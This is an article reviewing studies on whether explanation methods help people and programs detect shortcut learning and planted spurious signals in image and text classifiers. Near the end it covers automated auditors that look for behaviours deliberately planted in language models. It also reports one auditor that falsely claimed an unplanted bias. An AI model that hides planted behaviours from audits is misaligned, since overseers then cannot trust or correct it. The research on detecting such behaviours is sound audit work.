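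The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, the results did not indicate a problem. TCAV did not wrongly indicate shortcuts in normal networks. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, returned more images containing the signal for shortcut networks than for normal ones, but the auditor had to start from a test image that contained it.

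### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Of the 200, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. The table shows median ratings.

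| Explanation | Not warned, normal model | Not warned, shortcut model | Warned, normal model | Warned, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers concluded that none of the explanations was effective for people who didn't already know about the signal. Even among those who had been warned, only the people using TCAV rejected the shortcut model.

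If success means rejecting a bad model, people who weren't warned about the shortcut failed, since no unwarned group's median rating fell below the midpoint. But unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the shortcut model a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. These two methods seem to have made people a little uneasy. People who saw influential images gave both models a 3, so that method had no such effect.

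### A classifier that reads the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even when people can't see it. They replaced the human auditor with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether it came from a network with a shortcut. The Explainer Divergence Score is that classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

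They used two collections of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise. For each, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the other 30. These are the scores, as percentages:

| Pictures and planted signal | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
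|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 88.7 | 71.5 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 86.7 | 72.0 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 70.3 | 56.9 |

Every score was above chance. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with integrated gradients, even on pictures from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those attribution maps that would have alerted a person.

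They also criticise the earlier measures, whose units differ between kinds of explanation and which have no obvious zero. In a toy example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1 for perfect maps. Explainer Divergence Scores separated them better, with 0.51 for noise and 0.82 for perfect maps. This is a fair warning about the similarity index, but it doesn't invalidate the figures for X-rays and dogs. Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images scored close to zero in their own setup, so the scale evidently depends on the images.

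The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on explanations from 140 networks, labeled by whether each network used that particular signal. An auditor with such a collection already knows what to look for. A stricter test would train the classifier on networks with a stripe and test it on networks with a square. Both papers suggest that people miss the evidence, but they disagree about whether the evidence exists when the signal is absent from the image. The reply is more convincing on that question, particularly since the low cause-for-concern scores support it.

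### What carries over to text

A hospital tag is like a suspicious word, because it appears in a specific spot and a person can recognise it. The blur is like a formal tone or text length, which word highlights also tend to miss.

Auditors of text classifiers also need to look at the right examples. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal, and for the class associated with it. An auditor who has no particular signal in mind can't choose such inputs. If a name appears in 0.3% of reviews, a random sample of 100 reviews has a 74% chance of not including it, and then even perfectly faithful highlights can't reveal it.

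The false-alarm rates, like the earlier results for watermarks on pictures of cats and dogs, probably don't carry over to text, because words have no sharp edges. The gradient norm was excellent at finding planted tokens in BERT, but Bastings and colleagues scored it on classifiers that used those tokens, so their precision figures measure misses, not false alarms. Text does have an advantage over images, because a word recurs in exactly the same form and a program can count how often a classifier's highlights include "spielberg" across 10,000 reviews.

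### Searching through influential training examples

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used training-feature attribution, which highlights words in influential training examples, to look for unreported shortcuts in text. To find single-word shortcuts, they pooled the top word from each influential example and sorted these words by frequency.

The researchers applied this method to BERT's mistakes on a set of tweets labelled hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, after setting aside words from a list of hateful terms. The most frequent words were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Ordinary word attribution, pooled over the same mistakes, gave mostly punctuation, "you" and "the". When the researchers masked "white", 33.3% of predictions changed, compared with 13.6% for "you", 7.6% for "!" and 1.8% for a random word. This is good evidence that BERT used these words, but not that all of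 them are spurious. "White trash" is an insult, so masking "white" may remove real evidence.

The researchers' second discovery concerns yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training examples often had the same form. Rewording the question as "Is X and Y the same?" should never change the answer, but it changed 10% of predictions. Asking "Is X different from Y?" should always reverse the answer, but it changed only 23% of predictions. The form of the question was not correlated with a particular answer in the data, so this isn't a spurious correlation in the usual sense. The researchers found it by reading examples, without a list of suspected shortcuts.

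Nine graduate students then looked for planted cues in film reviews. The cues were neutral adjectives such as "cinematic", common first names, or pronouns. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try new texts on the classifier.

| Explanation | Cues identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
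| Both combined | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The students knew that there was a cue and that it consisted of specific words, but not which words. They had no normal classifier to examine, so the study can't show how often they would have wrongly reported a cue in one. The study is also very small. If each person either found the cue or didn't, confirming a difference between 32% and 47% in separate groups would take about 160 people per group.

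Bastings and colleagues object that averaging a gradient's components obscures planted words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged them to preserve the direction of a word's influence, so the 31.6% may understate what good highlights can do. However, the combined method also used averaged gradients, so the objection weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison. Even with averaging, highlights can reveal an easy cue. In 100 film reviews that all contained a rating such as "7/10", a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words in 64% of cases for plain gradients and 78% for integrated gradients.

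### Single highlights and aggregated ones

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) made the closest comparison between highlights on single texts and a summary of the whole model in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They recruited 173 crowd workers to study classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are poor at this task (about 60% accuracy, against 90% for BERT), so the workers had few preconceptions about which words mattered. The workers guessed the classifier's prediction for each review, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the experience the guest described. They saw explanations while practising but not during the test.

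Two groups saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Two others saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also received a list of the 20 words that model most associated with each label.

| Help during practice on BERT | Predictions changed, practice | Predictions changed, test | Drop in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
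| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Highlights from the linear imitation | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same highlights and the word list | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

Only the group with the word list did clearly better than the control group in the test. Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were visible, but people didn't learn anything from them that they could use on the next review. No explanation made people better at guessing the classifier's predictions.

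This is encouraging for aggregation, but Arora and colleagues did not test it on its own. The word list came from a different model than the LIME and integrated-gradients highlights, and workers who saw the list also saw highlights. The list summarised the whole classifier, not separate cohorts, and workers never had to say whether the listed words were legitimate evidence.

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked people to judge the 30 internal features that small convolutional networks used to summarise each text. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most across the training data. Ten crowd workers said which label, if any, the cloud was relevant to, and the researchers switched off features that the network used in a way that disagreed with the majority.

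In a task separating posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, the networks had learned that names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" indicated atheism. The workers only had to judge whether each cloud was relevant, so they did not need to suspect names beforehand. Switching off about 14 of the 30 features lowered the F1 score from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar posts but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere.

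The workers did less well with mixed clouds. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, they kept features for phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which contain both evidence of the occupation and a gender cue. Their choices still reduced the gap in false positives between genders from 0.250 to 0.163. In a classifier of abusive posts, however, their choices increased gender bias. The bias generally fell after one annotator switched off every feature that involved gendered words, but that annotator had to know what to look for. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not include a group that saw highlights on single texts. They also note that BERT's 768 features would take far more work to review.

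Research on images and audio is also moving towards aggregating evidence across examples. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that an image audit needs evidence from the whole dataset instead of one picture at a time. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) group the explanations of many sound recordings into recurring concepts for people to review. When the training data contained controlled correlations, this method revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause.

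### Automated auditors

A program can examine far more texts than a person, but someone must still tell it what to look for. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether attribution scores can flag biased predictions in hate speech detection. They measured bias by swapping the group mentioned in a comment and recording how much the predicted probability changed. The language model Qwen3-4B classified comments about race, and they flagged the half with the highest gradient-norm scores on group words. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest.

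Language models that judged the same predictions did worse than the attribution method. Qwen3-4B called only 86 of 4,000 biased, and those were less affected by the swap than the others. The larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, and those changed by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. But the attribution method had a list of group words to check, so its success was in confirming a suspected cue. Attribution scores were also unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Swapping the groups on a validation set and measuring the change worked better and usually takes less computation.

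Other programs also suggest possible shortcuts themselves, as GPT-4o does in Ravuru and Srivastava's work. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) ranks the recorded attributes of a medical dataset by how useful they are for predicting the label and how easily a model could detect them in the input. This produces a list of hypotheses, but only about attributes that someone recorded. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) forms hypotheses about an image classifier and also runs experiments to test them.

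Tests of automated auditors on language models can easily miss false alarms. In *AuditBench* (2026), one prompt tells the auditor that the researchers have planted a behaviour and that its job is to find it, so the auditor has no reason to answer that nothing is wrong.

*Distill to Detect* (2026) reports that in about 25% of open-ended audit sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that the researchers had never planned, and in about 60% of those sessions it was the only conclusion. If sessions are independent, someone who ran ten and believed every reported bias would have a 94% chance of making this mistake at least once. The researchers instead count how often separate sessions find the same preference. That helps with one-off errors, but this false alarm recurred, so they still need a clean model for comparison.

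### The missing experiment

No study seems to have tested highlights, human rationales and cohort comparisons together on shortcuts that the auditors did not suspect. Adebayo and colleagues included normal models and people who had no warning, but they used images and single explanations. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used text but told people that a cue existed. Arora and colleagues compared single highlights with a word list but did not ask anyone to identify a spurious correlation.

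A direct test could give one group of auditors highlights on single texts, and another group the same highlights pooled by cohort and shown beside the words people had marked as evidence. Some classifiers would have a planted shortcut and others none, and nobody taking part would know which. The auditors would have to name the shortcut or say they had found nothing. Planting tones and topics as well as words would show whether pooled highlights and human-marked words together help auditors find the shortcuts that highlights are most likely to miss.
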